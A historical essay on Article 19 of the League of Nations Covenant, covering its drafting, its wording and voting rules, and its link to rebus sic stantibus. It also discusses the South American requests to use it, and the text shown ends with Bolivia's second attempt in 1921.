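# Article 19 of the League Covenant and the failure of peaceful treaty revision

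## The 1919 peace settlement and the states that wanted it changed

Article 19 of the Covenant, the founding treaty of the League of Nations, dealt with changing other treaties. In full, it provided that "The Assembly may from time to time advise the reconsideration by Members of the ..." Every member state had a seat in the Assembly. The Assembly never gave advice under Article 19 between 10 January 1920, when the Covenant came into force, and 18 April 1946, when it voted to dissolve the League.

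Treaty revision, meaning a change in the terms of a treaty still in force, was a recurring dispute in European politics, mostly over the treaties that had ended the First World War. By the late 1930s Germany, Italy and Japan were changing the post-war order by unilateral acts and by war. Whether a working procedure for revision would have made any difference depends first on what the settlement took and from whom.

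### What the defeated states lost

The victors made a separate treaty with each defeated state. Germany signed at Versailles on 28 June 1919, Austria at Saint-Germain that September, Bulgaria at Neuilly in November, and Hungary at the Grand Trianon palace on 4 June 1920. Turkey signed a fifth treaty, at Sèvres, which never came into force. The other four treaties follow one plan, covering frontiers, the protection of minorities, limits on the army and reparations, and often share their wording.

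Germany lost land on nearly every side. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German territorial losses, Treaty of Versailles, 1919* lists Alsace-Lorraine (returned to France), Eupen and Malmedy (to Belgium), Northern Schleswig (to Denmark), the small Hultschin district (to Czechoslovakia), and parts of West Prussia and Silesia (to Poland). The League took over the industrial Saar region for fifteen years. Danzig, a largely German port, became a free city under League protection, and Memel on the Baltic ended up under Lithuanian control. The Polish Corridor, which gave Poland access to the sea, cut East Prussia off from the rest of Germany. The Peace Palace Library puts Poland's total gain from Germany at 51,800 square kilometres.

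By the museum's count, these losses came to 13 percent of Germany's European territory, a little over 27,000 square miles (about 70,000 square kilometres), and a tenth of its population. The Map as History, a historical atlas, puts the losses at 88,000 square kilometres and 8 million people, presumably because of a different counting method. Germany also gave up all its colonies. It could keep no troops or fortifications in the Rhineland, and its army could not exceed 100,000 men.

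With the military clauses, the Allies came close to promising a general reduction of armaments. On 16 June 1919 they told the German delegation that German disarmament would "facilitate and hasten" such a reduction, and that they intended to open negotiations on it. German governments pressed them to honour this for the next fourteen years. The German case for revision therefore concerned the country's standing among the powers as well as its territory, and a frontier commission could not have settled all of it.

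Hungary's losses were far larger in proportion. Zeidler (2014), in *Trianon, Treaty of*, lists them using data from the 1910 census. The figures exclude Croatia, which belonged to the Hungarian crown but had a separate status.

| Land of pre-war Hungary | Square kilometres | Population, 1910 | Of whom Hungarian by mother tongue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by Hungary | 92,963 | 7,615,117 | 6,730,996 |
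| To Romania | 103,093 | 5,257,467 | 1,704,851 |
| To Czechoslovakia | 61,633 | 3,517,568 | 1,063,020 |
| To Yugoslavia | 20,551 | 1,509,295 | 441,787 |
| To Austria | 4,020 | 291,618 | 26,183 |
| To Poland | 589 | 23,662 | 230 |
| To Italy | 21 | 49,806 | 6,493 |

Hungary lost two thirds of its territory, and Romania alone received more of it than Hungary kept. The table supports both sides of the later argument. About seven in ten people in the transferred lands were not Hungarian-speakers, which was the argument for detaching those lands. But more than three million people there did speak Hungarian, many of them close to the new borders, and the victors refused the plebiscites that Count Albert Apponyi, the head of the Hungarian delegation, requested in January 1920. One local vote, at Sopron in December 1921, returned that town and eight villages to Hungary. Apart from minor technical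 corrections, the frontier did not change again until the eve of the next war. Every interwar Hungarian government worked to change it, Zeidler writes, and Hungarians commonly called the lost provinces "occupied territories".

Austria, the German-speaking remainder of the Habsburg monarchy, lost Bohemia and Moravia to Czechoslovakia and South Tyrol and Trieste to Italy. The victors also forbade it to unite with Germany, whatever the two populations wanted. But it gained what became Burgenland from Hungary, another defeated state, under Hungary's peace treaty. Bulgaria lost some border districts to Yugoslavia and its Aegean coast, which eventually passed to Greece.

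### The Covenant as Part I of each treaty

The Covenant opens all four treaties. President Woodrow Wilson, who chaired the commission that drafted it, had wanted the League tied to the peace terms, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online. Germany therefore took on the Covenant's obligations to all the other parties when it ratified the Treaty of Versailles, but they did not owe the same obligations to Germany because it was not a member, according to the annotations to the US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*. Wright (1945), in *The Dumbarton Oaks Proposals and the League of Nations Covenant*, similarly notes that all the Central Powers signed treaties containing the Covenant, although it did not list them as original members.

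On 29 May 1919 the German delegation offered to negotiate on the basis of the Covenant if Germany could enter the League as an equal on signing the peace treaty. The Allies answered that they did not mean to exclude Germany indefinitely, but that "a definite test" would be necessary. A candidate had to give clear proof that it intended to keep its international obligations, above all those arising from the peace treaty. A defeated state therefore had to show that it would honour the settlement before it could sit in the one body with the power to advise reconsidering it. The League admitted Austria and Bulgaria within a year of its start, Hungary in 1922 and Germany only in 1926.

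The League was legally independent of the Treaty of Versailles from January 1920, but the political link was harder to undo because the treaty opened with the League's Covenant. The governments that planned the United Nations in 1944 kept its charter out of any peace treaty, a difference that Wright thought important.

### Assembly, Council and the unanimity rule

The League acted through an Assembly and a Council, with a permanent secretariat at Geneva. Each member had one vote in the Assembly and could send up to three representatives. The Assembly normally met once a year and could discuss any matter "affecting the peace of the world". The Council was smaller and met more often. The victorious great powers, in practice Britain, France, Italy and Japan, held permanent seats on it. It also had elected members, four at first and eleven by 1936. Only the Assembly could use the power granted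 by Article 19.

Under Article 5, decisions of the Assembly and the Council required "the agreement of all the Members of the League represented at the meeting", unless the Covenant or the peace treaty expressly provided otherwise. This unanimity rule did not apply to questions of procedure, such as appointing a committee of inquiry, which a majority could decide. The Covenant also allowed two thirds of the Assembly to admit a new member, and it excluded the votes of the parties when the Assembly reported on a dispute under Article 15. Japan's lone vote against the Assembly's findings on Manchuria in February 1933 therefore did not block them. Article 19 contains no such exception, so on a plain reading, a state that stood to lose from a revision could stop the Assembly from recommending it.

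### Article 10 and the duty to keep treaties

Article 10 counterbalanced Article 19 and was much the stronger of the two. League members undertook "to respect and preserve as against external aggression" one another's "territorial integrity and existing political independence", and the Council was to advise them on how to do this. For the states that had gained land in 1919 and 1920, this was a guarantee of their new borders.

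Strictly, Article 10 was a guarantee only against force. The Dutch jurist Struycken reported to a committee of the 1921 Assembly that the article's object was not to perpetuate the territorial order of the peace treaties, and that states could still modify that order by various legitimate means. His report appears in the notes to Kunz (1933), in *The Law of Nations, Static and Dynamic*. Kunz, a Vienna-trained international lawyer who had already written a book on revising the Paris treaties, favored change, but his notes are a useful record of what governments said and signed. They show that Canada disliked the guarantee enough to propose deleting Article 10, and that the Hungarian delegate in 1929 called Article 19 its indispensable complement and corrective.

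An older rule lay behind both articles, *pacta sunt servanda* (Latin for "agreements must be kept"). Under it, treaties bind the parties, who must perform them in good faith. The Covenant's preamble repeats the rule as "a scrupulous respect for all treaty obligations". International law in 1919 made no exception for a treaty that a defeated state had signed because it had no choice. The Hungarian delegation discussed rejecting the peace terms in May 1920 and concluded that refusal would be dangerous and futile, but Hungary's signature was still binding. In 1924 a French delegate, Henry de Jouvenel, gave the Assembly the view of the treaties' defenders when he said "Les traités sont notre loi" ("the treaties are our law").

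Kunz thought that this was only half of what a legal order needs. He called a law of nations "static" if it preserved the status quo and had no rules for its own peaceful modification, and he argued that such a system would change anyway, through breach and war. He also thought that law needed stability, since nobody is secure unless the rules in force are kept while they last. Most governments of the time would have agreed in the abstract that law needs both stability and a means of peaceful change, but they disagreed about which was missing.

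### The two camps, and where the sorting fails

The status quo powers were the states that benefited from the settlement and defended it, chiefly France, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia. They included this aim in their alliances. In January 1924 France and Czechoslovakia agreed to consult on any foreign question that might damage the order established by the peace treaties, and France agreed to similar clauses with Romania in 1926 and Yugoslavia in 1927. Yugoslavia and Romania had gone further in June 1921, with a treaty against an unprovoked attack by Hungary or Bulgaria aimed at the order established by the treaties of Trianon or Neuilly.

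The revisionist states wanted the settlement changed, by negotiation or otherwise. Germany, Hungary and Bulgaria clearly belong in this group, as does Austria, though it was less vocal. In May 1930 the French government circulated a plan for a European union that made economic union depend on security. The replies from Germany, Italy, Hungary and Austria all stressed the need for change instead. The French lawyer Georges Scelle remarked that the union had run into the quarrel between revisionists and supporters of the status quo before it even existed.

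Italy is the first difficult case among the states that wanted the settlement changed, because it was a victor. It had gained territory from Austria and held a permanent seat on the Council, and in 1924 and 1926 it signed treaties with Czechoslovakia and Romania that Kunz groups with the French ones. But in June 1928 Mussolini told his country that treaties "cannot be eternal". Disappointment partly explains this. In 1920 Britain and France had agreed to recognise a zone of special Italian interests in Anatolia, but the agreement depended on the Treaty of Sèvres and failed with it.

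Japan is harder to classify. Like Italy, it held a permanent Council seat, and it received Germany's Pacific islands north of the equator under a League mandate. The Treaty of Versailles also gave it Germany's rights in the Chinese province of Shandong (then written Shantung). China, one of the victors, refused to sign for that reason and entered the League through the Austrian treaty instead. Japan had grievances from the conference, including the rejection of its proposed clause on racial equality, but it had lost no land there. In the 1930s it came to want a new order in East Asia, which revising the four peace treaties would not have created.

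Britain had gained from the settlement but never defended it as firmly as France did. In 1920 Prime Minister David Lloyd George and his Italian counterpart, Francesco Saverio Nitti, were keen to reopen the Hungarian terms, while the British Foreign Office wanted the matter settled. Under the Locarno agreements of 1925, Britain guaranteed Germany's western frontier but not its eastern one, the one most Germans wanted to move.

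The United States had done as much as anyone to shape the Covenant but did not join the League. Kunz writes that this was partly because it was unwilling to guarantee the status quo of 1919 for ever. Its separate treaty with Germany, signed in August 1921, provides that Part I of the Treaty of Versailles, which contains the Covenant, does not bind the United States. The status quo powers therefore had to defend the settlement without the country whose president had insisted on tying it to the League.

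### Who was in the League, and when

A member could leave the League on two years' notice if it had fulfilled its international obligations by then. Four of the states that wanted the settlement changed used this right.

| State | Joined | Gave notice | Last day of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 10 January 1920 | 27 March 1933 | 26 March 1935 |
| Italy | 10 January 1920 | 11 December 1937 | 9 December 1939 |
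| Hungary | 18 September 1922 | April 1939 (inferred from the two-year rule) | 9 April 1941 |
| Germany | 8 September 1926 | 19 October 1933 | 20 October 1935 |

The last column follows the US State Department's membership list, although the department's own commentary dates the Japanese, German and Italian exits a day later. Wright counts sixteen withdrawals, ten of them by Latin American states with no stake in Europe's frontiers, so leaving the League was not in itself a sign of revisionism. The three great powers did not leave over Article 19 either. Japan cited an "irreconcilable divergence of views" with the League after the findings on Manchuria. When Germany left the Disarmament Conference, five days before giving notice to the League, it blamed the heavily armed states for refusing to disarm. Italy gave no reason in its telegram beyond a decision of the Fascist Grand Council.

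Germany formally remained a member until 1935, but it stopped attending as soon as it gave notice of withdrawal. All four states sat in the Assembly together, before any had given notice, only in the seven regular sessions from 1926 to 1932.

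## What Article 19 allowed the League to do

In those seven sessions, a government that wanted the Assembly to take up a treaty could rely on only one sentence of the Covenant. President Wilson's first plan was stronger and would have allowed borders to be changed without the consent of the state that held the land.

### How Wilson's proviso became a separate article

On 10 December 1918, on the way to the peace conference, Wilson told the American experts that the League would mean independence and territorial integrity, plus "later alteration of terms and alteration of boundaries" if someone could show injustice or changed conditions. He expected such changes to become easier as the passions of the war subsided. This account comes from the notes of the geographer Isaiah Bowman, which Wright (1936) quotes in *Article 19 of the League Covenant and the Doctrine “Rebus Sic Stantibus”*.

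Wilson had already drafted a clause to this effect, taking much of it from a text that his adviser Colonel Edward House wrote in July 1918. A marked-up typescript of Wilson's *Draft Covenant* puts the guarantee of borders and the exception to it in the same article. The powers guarantee each other's independence and territory but allow two kinds of territorial readjustment. The first kind are those that become necessary under the principle of self-determination because racial conditions, aspirations or political relationships have changed. The second are those that three-fourths of the Delegates (the body that became the Assembly) judge to be in the "manifest interest of the peoples concerned". Any readjustment must also be "agreeable to those peoples", and it may involve material compensation. The article ends with the powers accepting that the peace of the world matters more than any question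 of political jurisdiction or boundary.

Under this plan, the state that stood to lose land would have had a vote but no veto. However, Wilson did not define the "peoples concerned", provide for a plebiscite, or explain who would carry out a change that the losing state resisted. The revisions marked on the typescript made the procedure harder by requiring an Executive Council to agree first to anything the Delegates did, and three negative votes in the council amounted to a veto. With five great powers, the council would have had nine members, and France would have needed only two of the others to vote with it to stop a change.

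In his memoir, *The Peace Negotiations* (1921), Wilson's secretary of state, Robert Lansing, reprinted the version that Wilson laid before the American delegation on 10 January 1919. Wilson and others then wrote several more drafts. Shoemaker (1936), in *Woodrow Wilson's contribution to the covenant of the League of Nations*, concluded from the drafts that Wilson "acted more as an editor than as an author". That fits the history of this clause, which others changed more than Wilson did.

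Lord Robert Cecil, who led the British work on the League, began instead with a plan that neither guaranteed territory nor provided for changing it. Once a guarantee was under discussion, he proposed to withdraw it from any territory whose transfer the League had advised. This was milder than Wilson's proposal because a state that rejected the advice would have kept the land, but the other members would no longer have had to help defend it.

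David Hunter Miller, the American delegation's legal adviser, told Cecil that his proposal "would simply tend to legalize agitation in Eastern Europe for a future war". He had criticised Wilson's proviso on similar grounds. He worried that a neighbour could stir up unrest in a border district, get the League to advise that the district should change hands, and then attack land that no one was bound to protect. According to Wright, Cecil suggested a separate clause on revising treaties only after this objection.

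Miller and his British counterpart, C. J. B. Hurst, therefore most likely removed the proviso. The two lawyers combined the American and British drafts at the start of February 1919, and their text contained the guarantee without any exception for territorial change. Wilson disliked the combined draft enough to write another of his own, but he did not restore the proviso. It is harder to establish why he gave it up. Miller's argument may have persuaded him, or he may have thought a simple guarantee would be easier to get through a conference full of states that had just gained territory.

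The Commission on the League of Nations, which Wilson chaired, thus never had to vote the proviso down. M. Florence Wilson's *Documentary History of the Treaty of Peace*, which traces each article through the Commission's minutes, lists several attempts to change the guarantee. Cecil moved to delete the words "and preserve as against external aggression", which would have required members to respect one another's borders but not to defend them. The Commission refused. Later, the British delegation proposed the clause that became Article 19, and the Commission accepted it with a change of wording from President Wilson. Wright credits Miller with limiting the Assembly's power to advice, so Miller had probably suggested the president's wording.

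The clause attracted little attention after that. Florence Wilson gives three page references for it, and two concern only its number, which changed from 23 to 25 to 24 and finally to 19. The article on the Monroe Doctrine set off a long argument between the French and American delegations. Yet separating revision from the guarantee had considerably changed the terms. A state now held its territory under Article 10 whatever the Assembly advised, and no one had to consult the inhabitants.

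### Clemenceau's letter of 16 June 1919

Germany took no part in this. On 9 May 1919 its delegation sent Georges Clemenceau, the president of the conference, its own 66-article scheme for a League. The Allies replied on 22 May that the Covenant's proposals were "much more practical" and declined to discuss the matter until the League existed, according to the US State Department's notes to the treaty.

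Clemenceau signed the letter that accompanied the Allies' final reply of 16 June. In an often-quoted passage, he wrote that the treaty created machinery for settling international problems by discussion and consent, through which the 1919 settlement could be modified from time to time as new facts and conditions arose. Germans could fairly take this as an admission by the victors that the terms were not final. The passage is also more generous in tone than anything in Article 19.

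Clemenceau's promise of modification by consent added very little legally. A state could withhold its consent without breaking the promise, and Germany could not yet sit in the Assembly, which was supposed to handle treaty revision. The British government was more guarded in its official commentary on the finished Covenant. Wright notes that the commentary's only guidance on Article 19 was to read it together with Article 11, which dealt with threats of war.

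### The wording in English and French

Under Article 19, the Assembly "may" advise, so it could reject a request or leave it unanswered without breaching the Covenant. The phrase "from time to time" meant that the Assembly could use the power more than once, but it set no timetable. Article 8, on disarmament, required members to reconsider any agreed plan for reducing arms at least every ten years. Because Article 19 had no such review date, a dissatisfied state had to raise its own grievance each time and take the diplomatic consequences.

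Under the wording that Miller secured, the Assembly could only "advise". No member had to follow the advice, and the Covenant attached no consequence to ignoring it. Even the Council's reports on disputes under Article 15 had more effect, since members promised not to go to war with a party that complied with a unanimous report. The Assembly could advise only "reconsideration by Members of the League". It could ask governments to look at a treaty again, and perhaps suggest new terms, but they had no duty to discuss its suggestions. It could not address this advice to a treaty party outside the League, such as the United States, which never joined. Sir Frederick Pollock, an English jurist who wrote one of the first commentaries on the Covenant, thought that Article 19 pointed towards the revision of international law but did not adequately provide for it.

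The most difficult word is "inapplicable". It could describe any treaty, not only the peace treaties. But a treaty had to "have become" inapplicable, which suggests a change after it came into force. On that reading, a state could not succeed merely by showing that the terms had been harsh or unjust from the start, which is what Germans and Hungarians believed about theirs. A committee of jurists took a narrow view of the word in 1921.

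Transfers of territory raised a further problem because revising a treaty might not extend to "arrangements already executed" under it, as the British international lawyer Sir John Fischer Williams pointed out in a 1934 book. Once Hungary had ceded a county and Romania had taken over its government, the clause ordering the transfer had been carried out, and nothing left in it could become inapplicable. Limits on an army and yearly reparation payments are different, because a state has to keep applying them. The treaty half of Article 19 therefore suited disarmament and reparations better than frontiers, which were Hungary's main grievance and one of Germany's main grievances.

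A frontier fitted more easily under "international conditions whose continuance might endanger the peace of the world". The claimant did not have to show that circumstances had changed, or even that a treaty was involved, but it did have to show danger. Although "might" is a low standard, the danger had to be to "the peace of the world", which a small, disarmed state would have struggled to show and a large, angry one could have shown easily. The test therefore depended on how much trouble a grievance could cause, which is a poor guide to whether the grievance was just, and it gave governments a reason to keep agitation alive. Miller had raised the same objection to Cecil's earlier plan.

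Article 11 overlapped with this part of the text, since it gave every member the right to bring to the League's attention any "circumstance" that threatened international peace. Wright thought the difference between "circumstance" and "condition" might matter. A circumstance suggests a new event, such as military activity or a new tariff law, while a condition suggests an established state of affairs that someone considers unjust. If so, a government with an old grievance had only Article 19 until a new incident allowed it to use Article 11.

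The French text, which is equally authentic, differs slightly from the English. It allows the Assembly to "inviter les Membres de la Société à procéder à un nouvel examen" (invite the members to undertake a new examination) of both inapplicable treaties and dangerous "situations internationales". In the English text, members reconsider treaties but only consider conditions. In *The Permanence of Treaties* (1928), Fischer Williams judged that the English version clearly gave the better sense. The French wording fits situations less well because governments cannot re-examine a situation they have never examined.

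The French wording is nevertheless closer to the English draft of February 1919, which used "reconsideration" for both treaties and conditions. It also gave supporters of revision a small advantage, because calling for a new examination of a frontier implies that it was examined before, in 1919 or 1920, and that the result may have been wrong. But "inviter" is, if anything, weaker than "advise", because one can invite governments to look at a question without having a view on the answer. Under either text, the Assembly could at most ask governments to negotiate again.

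### Whether one state could block the advice

The Assembly had to vote before it could advise anything, and jurists disagreed about how many votes it needed. Cecil had suggested the unanimity rule in Article 5, and according to Florence Wilson, the Commission accepted that article with little discussion. Nobody seems to have asked how the rule would apply to Article 19, whose purpose was to let the League raise matters that some members wanted left alone.

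The strict view was that advice needed the agreement of every member represented, including the state asked to give something up. The third edition of Oppenheim's *International Law*, a standard English textbook, took this view, and the Chilean delegate argued for it in the Assembly of 1921. The plain text of Article 5 supports it, and Article 15 shows that the drafters excluded the votes of interested parties when they wanted to.

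Fischer Williams thought, "on the whole", that the Assembly needed unanimity among everyone except the states it was advising. He argued that requiring both parties to agree would make the article useless, because parties who both thought a treaty inapplicable would change it themselves. He could have cited a 1925 advisory opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League-era world court, on the frontier between Turkey and Iraq. The Court held that the Council had to be unanimous but that the votes of Britain and Turkey did not count, because no one should be judge in their own case. The parallel is imperfect because the Council was making a binding decision about that frontier, and a state that only receives advice has less need of protection from a biased vote.

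The German jurists Walther Schücking and Hans Wehberg went further and argued in their commentary on the Covenant that a majority was enough. Miller, too, questioned whether giving "advice" was a "decision" in the sense of Article 5. This view is attractive because advice would leave the losing state's legal rights intact. But a formal finding by most of the world's governments that a frontier ought to be reconsidered would still have politically damaged the state that held the land, and governments in that position were certain to treat it as a decision.

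The table below shows what each reading required if fifty members voted, including the claimant and the state that held the disputed land. It also shows Wilson's draft for comparison.

| Rule | Supporters | Votes needed | Smallest group that could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity of all members | Oppenheim's editor; the Chilean delegate | 50 of 50 | The holder alone |
| Unanimity without the two parties | Fischer Williams | 48 of 48 | Any one other member |
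| Simple majority | Schücking and Wehberg | 26 of 50 | 25 members |
| Three-fourths of the Delegates | Wilson's draft | 38 of 50 | 13 members |

Fischer Williams's version would have helped a European claimant very little, because the states that held disputed land were mostly allied with one another. If Hungary had asked for a change to its frontier with Romania, Czechoslovakia or Yugoslavia could have voted no in Romania's place. A hesitant government could abstain without blocking the request, since the Assembly's rules treated abstaining members as absent, but a determined ally would not have abstained.

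The Assembly never settled the question, because it never voted on a proposal to give such advice. The voting rule for Article 11 was also unclear, and a League commission of jurists that met in June 1935 to consider action under that article could not agree whether it required unanimity. Some private groups suggested amending the Covenant to exclude interested states from votes under Article 19. But a different rule might not have been enough. Wright reports that the American political scientist Pitman Potter believed Germany, Austria, Hungary and Bulgaria, among others, had not applied for revision because they were certain they could not win a favourable vote. If Potter was right, the claimants lacked even a majority.

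### Article 19 and *rebus sic stantibus*

Lawyers also argued over whether Article 19 was just a new form of *rebus sic stantibus* (roughly, "as long as things stand as they are"), the old doctrine that a fundamental change of circumstances may release a party from a treaty. This doctrine is the traditional exception to *pacta sunt servanda*, the rule that agreements must be kept, and its limits were very uncertain in the 1920s.

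Fischer Williams compared the doctrine of changed circumstances to the English rule on the frustration of contracts, citing the cases that arose when King Edward VII's coronation was postponed in 1902. In the best known, a man had hired rooms to watch the procession, and the court excused him from paying the balance because the procession, on which the bargain depended, had not taken place. Fischer Williams also cited a Roman example, in which a man promises to hand over the slave Stichus on a certain day and Stichus dies before it. The promise lapses if the man was not at fault. Both cases depend on what the parties must have assumed when they made the agreement, and a court can decide whether that assumption has failed. Fischer Williams and Arnold McNair, another British jurist, took the doctrine to be a legal rule of this kind.

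Governments sometimes meant something much looser by it. Under what Wright calls the political conception, a state may denounce a treaty whenever it thinks the treaty conflicts with its important interests. This would leave very little of the duty to keep treaties, and the great powers had publicly rejected it. After Russia repudiated the limits on its Black Sea fleet, they met in London in 1871 and declared that no power could free itself from a treaty without the consent of the other parties.

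In 1926 China claimed the right to end its 1865 treaty with Belgium. The Belgian government replied that Article 19 confirmed the principle of *rebus sic stantibus* by providing a procedure for revising treaties that had become inapplicable. France took the same position in the *Free Zones* case, its dispute with Switzerland over customs-free districts around Geneva. Both governments also suggested that a state could no longer cancel a treaty on its own because conditions had changed, at least until it had exhausted the procedure under Article 19. Demetre Negulesco, a Romanian judge, agreed in a dissenting opinion in the *Free Zones* case.

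Belgium made this argument while trying to hold China to a treaty, and France made it while trying to escape old obligations to Switzerland. It appealed to both because it took the decision away from the party with the most to gain. Under the doctrine alone, a state that wanted to end a treaty would be the first to judge whether circumstances had changed enough. If Article 19 came first, other governments would have to examine the claim before the state could act on it.

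Wright accepted that the article "looks in the same direction" as the doctrine of changed circumstances, and was willing to suppose that a state had to use the article first. But he denied that the Assembly had to follow the doctrine when it gave advice. His position seems the stronger of the two, because a successful plea of changed circumstances releases a state from its obligation, whereas advice under Article 19 leaves the treaty binding until the parties agree on something else. Whether circumstances have changed enough is a question of law, and Fischer Williams wanted an international court to define the limits. The Assembly, as a political body, could consider whether a change was wise. It could also advise members about a dangerous condition that had not changed since 1919 and that no treaty had created.

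Article 19 would have been less useful if it had been equated with rebus sic stantibus, the doctrine that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a party from a treaty. The Assembly could then have acted only where a party was already entitled to release, and such a party hardly needed its advice. In particular, the article would have been no help with frontiers, because the doctrine concerns continuing obligations and fits a completed cession badly. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) now excludes boundary treaties from the doctrine altogether.

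Belgium and France held that a state could not denounce a treaty until it had exhausted Article 19, which left open the possibility that it could do so afterwards. Neither government explained how to tell when Article 19 had been exhausted. Because the Assembly needed unanimity, a single member could prevent it from giving advice indefinitely. The claimant might count that as a refusal, while the other party insisted that the matter was still pending.

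### A frontier claim from agenda to negotiation

A claim depended on many separate decisions, as an invented case shows. Suppose Aldria ceded the border district of Tessen to Brenia in a peace treaty of 1920. Sixty thousand of Tessen's eighty thousand people speak Aldrian. In 1928 Aldria asks the Assembly to advise reconsidering the frontier. Brenia has a defensive alliance with two other League members.

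Aldria first has to get its request onto the agenda. As a League member it can submit the request itself, whereas in 1920 it would have needed another member to do so. A majority can decide the agenda because it is a matter of procedure, so Brenia cannot keep the request off by itself. But Brenia can argue that the subject is an ordinary dispute for the Council, or that even discussing frontiers will unsettle the whole region. If most members agree, or want to avoid the quarrel, the request goes no further. Aldria's friends may also advise it to withdraw the request to avoid a public defeat.

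The Assembly then has to decide whether the claim falls within Article 19, and it will probably ask a committee of lawyers. Aldria will struggle to argue that the treaty is inapplicable, because the transfer of Tessen took place years ago. It has to argue instead that the present frontier is a condition that might endanger the peace of the world. Its delegate will weaken the evidence of danger if he promises that Aldria will never use force, but Brenia will accuse him of making threats if he hints that his people's patience is running out. The lawyers could stop the claim a second time by finding that a local grievance does not threaten world peace.

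If the claim survives, someone has to establish the facts. Brenia will dispute the language figures and may say that most of the inhabitants are content. The Assembly can appoint a commission of inquiry by majority vote, and Wright mentions that the British League of Nations Union and its Austrian counterpart wanted this to become the recognised procedure. Article 19 does not require an inquiry, though, and Brenia can refuse to let the commissioners into Tessen. The Assembly might then postpone the question until the next year's session, and could do so again the year after.

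The Assembly then votes on the advice itself. On the strict reading of Article 5, Brenia can defeat the claim by voting no. On Fischer Williams's reading, Brenia's vote does not count, but a no vote from either of its allies is enough to defeat the claim. Aldria can win against organised opposition only on the majority reading. Even then, Brenia will make the respectable legal argument that the advice is void because the Assembly needed unanimity.

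Now suppose the allies abstain and the Assembly advises both governments to reconsider the frontier. Brenia can decline without breaking any rule, and Article 10 still protects its possession of Tessen. If Aldria sends in troops, it is the aggressor, and the members that advised reconsideration must preserve Brenia's territory. Under Cecil's discarded proposal, Brenia would have lost the members' protection for Tessen if it had refused a transfer that the League advised.

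Suppose Brenia is more accommodating and agrees to talk. It has then followed the advice in full, even if it reconsiders the frontier and decides to keep it. It might offer Aldrian-language schools or easier border crossings instead. If the two governments do agree to move the line, the other signatories of the 1920 treaty may claim a say, and Brenia's parliament has to approve the loss of territory. Any of them can end the process. The inhabitants of Tessen, sixty thousand Aldrian-speakers and twenty thousand others, cannot, because they have no right to be consulted. Wilson's draft would at least have required that the change be agreeable to them.

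Aldria had another way to get the League's attention. Fischer Williams expected that Article 19 would probably serve mainly to support the case for change when a dispute came up under Article 11 or Article 15. Wright doubted that Article 15 would help much, because it barred the Council from making recommendations on matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but he saw no such limit in Article 11. To use Article 11, however, Aldria needed a new event, such as a riot in Tessen or an exchange of fire at the border. Such an event could have brought the district before the Council within days, while a peaceful request under Article 19 might never have got past the Assembly's agenda.

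## The requests to use Article 19

Peru and Bolivia sent the League the first requests under Article 19 on 1 November 1920, two weeks before the Assembly first met. China followed in 1925 and 1929. All three countries complained about treaties much older than the peace settlement of 1919 and 1920, so the Assembly first had to interpret its power in cases that did not involve a European frontier. But whatever it decided about "inapplicable" treaties for Bolivia would also apply to Hungary, and Chile, which opposed both South American requests, drew other governments' attention to this.

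### Peru and Bolivia against Chile

Chile had defeated Peru and Bolivia in a war that began in 1879. Under the Treaty of Ancón of 1883, which appears among the case papers of the International Court of Justice (2014), Peru ceded the coastal province of Tarapacá "in perpetuity and unconditionally". Chile was to hold two more provinces, Tacna and Arica, for ten years, after which a plebiscite would decide who kept them. By 1920 the plebiscite was about 25 years overdue. Bolivia had lost its entire coast. It signed a truce in 1884 and permanently ceded the territory in a treaty of October 1904, in which Chile agreed to build a railway from Arica to La Paz and to let Bolivian trade pass freely to the Pacific.

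Alfaro Martínez (2015), in *Chile en la Sociedad de las Naciones*, reconstructs the dispute from the archives of the Chilean foreign ministry. Peru asked for a new examination and revision of the 1883 treaty. It accused Chile of failing to hold the plebiscite, of keeping Tacna and Arica by force, and of periodically expelling Peruvians from both provinces and even from Tarapacá. Bolivia said that Chile had imposed the 1904 treaty under pressure and had not carried out some of its fundamental points. It also complained that the treaty cut it off from the sea and held back its economy. It called this a permanent threat of war, citing a large mobilisation of troops on the Chilean frontier as proof.

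Most of these complaints fitted Article 19 badly. If Chile had forced Bolivia to sign, the treaty had not "become" inapplicable. If Chile had failed to carry out its promises, the normal remedy for that breach was to make it perform them. Peru's position was especially awkward. According to a confidential Chilean memorandum, Peru meant to ask first for the return of all three provinces and, failing that, for the plebiscite. Its fallback therefore relied on the same treaty that it wanted the Assembly to call inapplicable.

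Chile had been neutral in the World War and first had to decide whether to join the League. Maximiliano Ibáñez, its representative in France, wanted to wait and do whatever the United States did. Agustín Edwards, its representative in Britain, thought that staying out would give Chile's old enemies a strong advantage, and a new foreign minister agreed with him. The minister told the delegates to make one reservation, that Chile was not submitting the question of Tacna and Arica to the League.

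The Chilean delegation replied to Peru on 25 November 1920 and used the same arguments against Bolivia. It said that the requests relied on principles that Articles 15 and 19 did not contain. It also argued that Peru and Bolivia had dragged Chile into the war, that Chile had repeatedly offered peace before its final victory, and that all the parties had negotiated the treaties freely. Finally, it claimed that Chile had carried out the treaties in all their substantial parts. This last claim was hard to reconcile with the fact that the plebiscite required by the treaty with Peru had not taken place, but it was much stronger against Bolivia, whose treaty did not provide for one.

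Chile also tried to isolate the claimants. Argentina promised to leave the matter to the countries directly concerned, and Brazil told its delegates to work with Chile on South American questions. The Japanese ambassador told the Chileans that he opposed putting Bolivia's request on the agenda. The French delegate, Gabriel Hanotaux, wanted Chile's help if anyone proposed admitting Germany to the League, in which case France would insist that Germany first declare its sincere wish to fulfil the Treaty of Versailles. The Chilean delegate Manuel Rivas Vicuña advised his government to agree, saying that helping France would serve Chile's own most fundamental interests. These accounts come from Chilean diplomats reporting their own successes, so they may exaggerate how much support Chile had. Still, they show that Chile and France both understood how the South American requests related to the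 European settlement.

The Chilean delegates credited Rodrigo Octavio of Brazil with persuading both claimants to withdraw. Peru reserved the right to resubmit its request but never did. In private talks its delegate offered to send the question of Tacna and Arica to arbitration. Chile refused, arguing that the treaty prescribed a plebiscite, although its foreign ministry had information that Chile would lose one. In June 1929 the two countries signed a treaty under which Peru recovered Tacna and Chile kept Arica.

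### Bolivia's second attempt and the jurists' report

Bolivia withdrew its request when Peru withdrew its own, but only so that it could go on the next year's agenda. The president of the Assembly, Paul Hymans of Belgium, accepted this under the rules of procedure. Chile protested that the League had no competence to revise treaties and existed to consolidate them. It added that revising the 1904 treaty would justify revising all the other treaties on which world peace rested.

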